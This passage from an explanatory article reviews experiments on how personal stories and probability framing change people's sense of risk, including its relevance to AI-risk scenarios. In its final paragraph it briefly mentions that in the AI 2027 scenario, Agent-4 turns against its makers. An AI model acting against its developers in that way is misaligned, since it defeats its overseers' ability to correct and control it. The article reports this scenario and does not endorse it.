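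The first experiment, with 1,007 participants, was about American science funding. In the story, they faced a 14-month wait for a specialist because the government had cut the grants that train such doctors. The second, with 894 participants, was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupts everyday life. Each experiment randomly assigned people to three groups. One group spent six or seven minutes writing the personal story, another read an existing story on the same subject, and the third used the system to write about something unrelated, either meeting a celebrity or hearing sounds turn into colours.

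Afterwards, the researchers measured "psychological closeness" with questions such as how clearly people could imagine the effects on their own lives. They also measured attitudes to policy, such as how much the government should spend. The table shows the personal story's advantage in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

| Outcome | Personal story compared with | Science funding | Satellite security |
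|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness | Reading an existing story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness | Writing about something unrelated | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Attitudes | Reading an existing story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Attitudes | Writing about something unrelated | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

If the answers followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.36 would mean that the average person in the personal-story group felt closer to the issue than about 64% of those who read the existing story. For a difference of 0.90, the figure would be about 82%.

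Closeness rose by almost the same amount in both experiments, but attitudes to science funding changed far less than attitudes to satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that people already had firmer opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage over the previous two years. They didn't test this explanation directly, but if it is right, personal stories may change attitudes to AI less now than they would have when few people had an opinion on it.

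The comparison with an existing story is fairer in the satellite experiment, where both groups dealt with the consequences of an attack. In the science experiment, the existing story was about a new treatment that cured a girl's cancer, which is a different subject from a delayed appointment. Participants answered all the questions immediately after the task, so nobody knows how long the effects lasted.

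Both experiments show that a few minutes of writing can make a danger feel close whether or not it is likely. Ashkinaze and colleagues warn that someone could use the system to make an invented risk feel personal. But neither experiment concerned AI risk, and the results don't show that the personal stories misled anyone about probability, because the researchers didn't ask how likely people thought the cuts or the attack were.

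The participants' comments show that details can make a story less credible as well as more credible. The 14-month wait was the second most common reason participants gave for saying the science story worked, and also the second most common complaint about it. Of 78 substantive complaints about the satellite story, 29 were that it was implausible, and one participant called it "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Critch's listeners may have similarly used a detail they didn't believe to dismiss everything else.

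### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

A remedy has to address both how likely readers think the particular story is and how likely they think it is that something like it will happen. Improving the first estimate can easily make the second worse, as when a reader sees that Sable's plan is unlikely and stops worrying about AI altogether.

Telling several different stories ought to help with the second estimate. Critch found that hearing one story after another could eventually convince people that there were many routes to disaster, but it took a long time. Asking the audience to think of the routes themselves could backfire. In an experiment on heart disease, people with no family history of it felt at less risk after listing eight habits that raise the risk than after listing eight that lower it. They may have reasoned that if eight bad habits were so hard to think of, they couldn't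 have many. When people listed only three habits, the result reversed. A storyteller who wants to use several stories should probably supply them and make sure the routes differ in more than the weapon used.

The seemingly obvious solution of giving probabilities has been tested more, with discouraging results. In seven main experiments and six supplementary ones, Karmarkar and Kupor (2022) found that people's estimates of an outcome fall when they learn the probabilities of the separate pathways that lead to it. Each pathway is less likely than the outcome as a whole, and the small numbers seem to lower people's estimates of the total. Someone who reads ten stories, each marked "5%", might well estimate a total far below 40%. Karmarkar and Kupor note that in some earlier research, estimates rose when people learned about causes without such figures, so a writer may be able to raise the estimate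 by omitting the numbers or lower it by including them.

Using counts instead of percentages has worked better, at least against the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Sixty-five per cent of the students gave a higher percentage for the second group, even though it is part of the first. When the researchers asked how many men out of 100 were in each group, only 25% of students made this mistake. Among students who also estimated how many of the men were over 55, 11% did.

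A scenario writer could borrow this technique by asking readers to picture 100 possible futures and decide in how many the story comes true. It might not work as well, because possible futures are harder to imagine counting than the men in a survey.

Critch prefers to give a general argument before any story, so that listeners can't dismiss the danger by thinking of a way to prevent one scenario. His informal trials of this approach don't show whether people's estimates of the danger's likelihood became more accurate.

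None of the experiments described here used a story with branching endings. The two endings of *AI 2027* show that the outcome isn't settled, but without odds, readers may assume that both are equally likely or believe the one they prefer. The branch also comes late, after Agent-4 has turned against its makers, so readers don't see the uncertainty in the earlier events.
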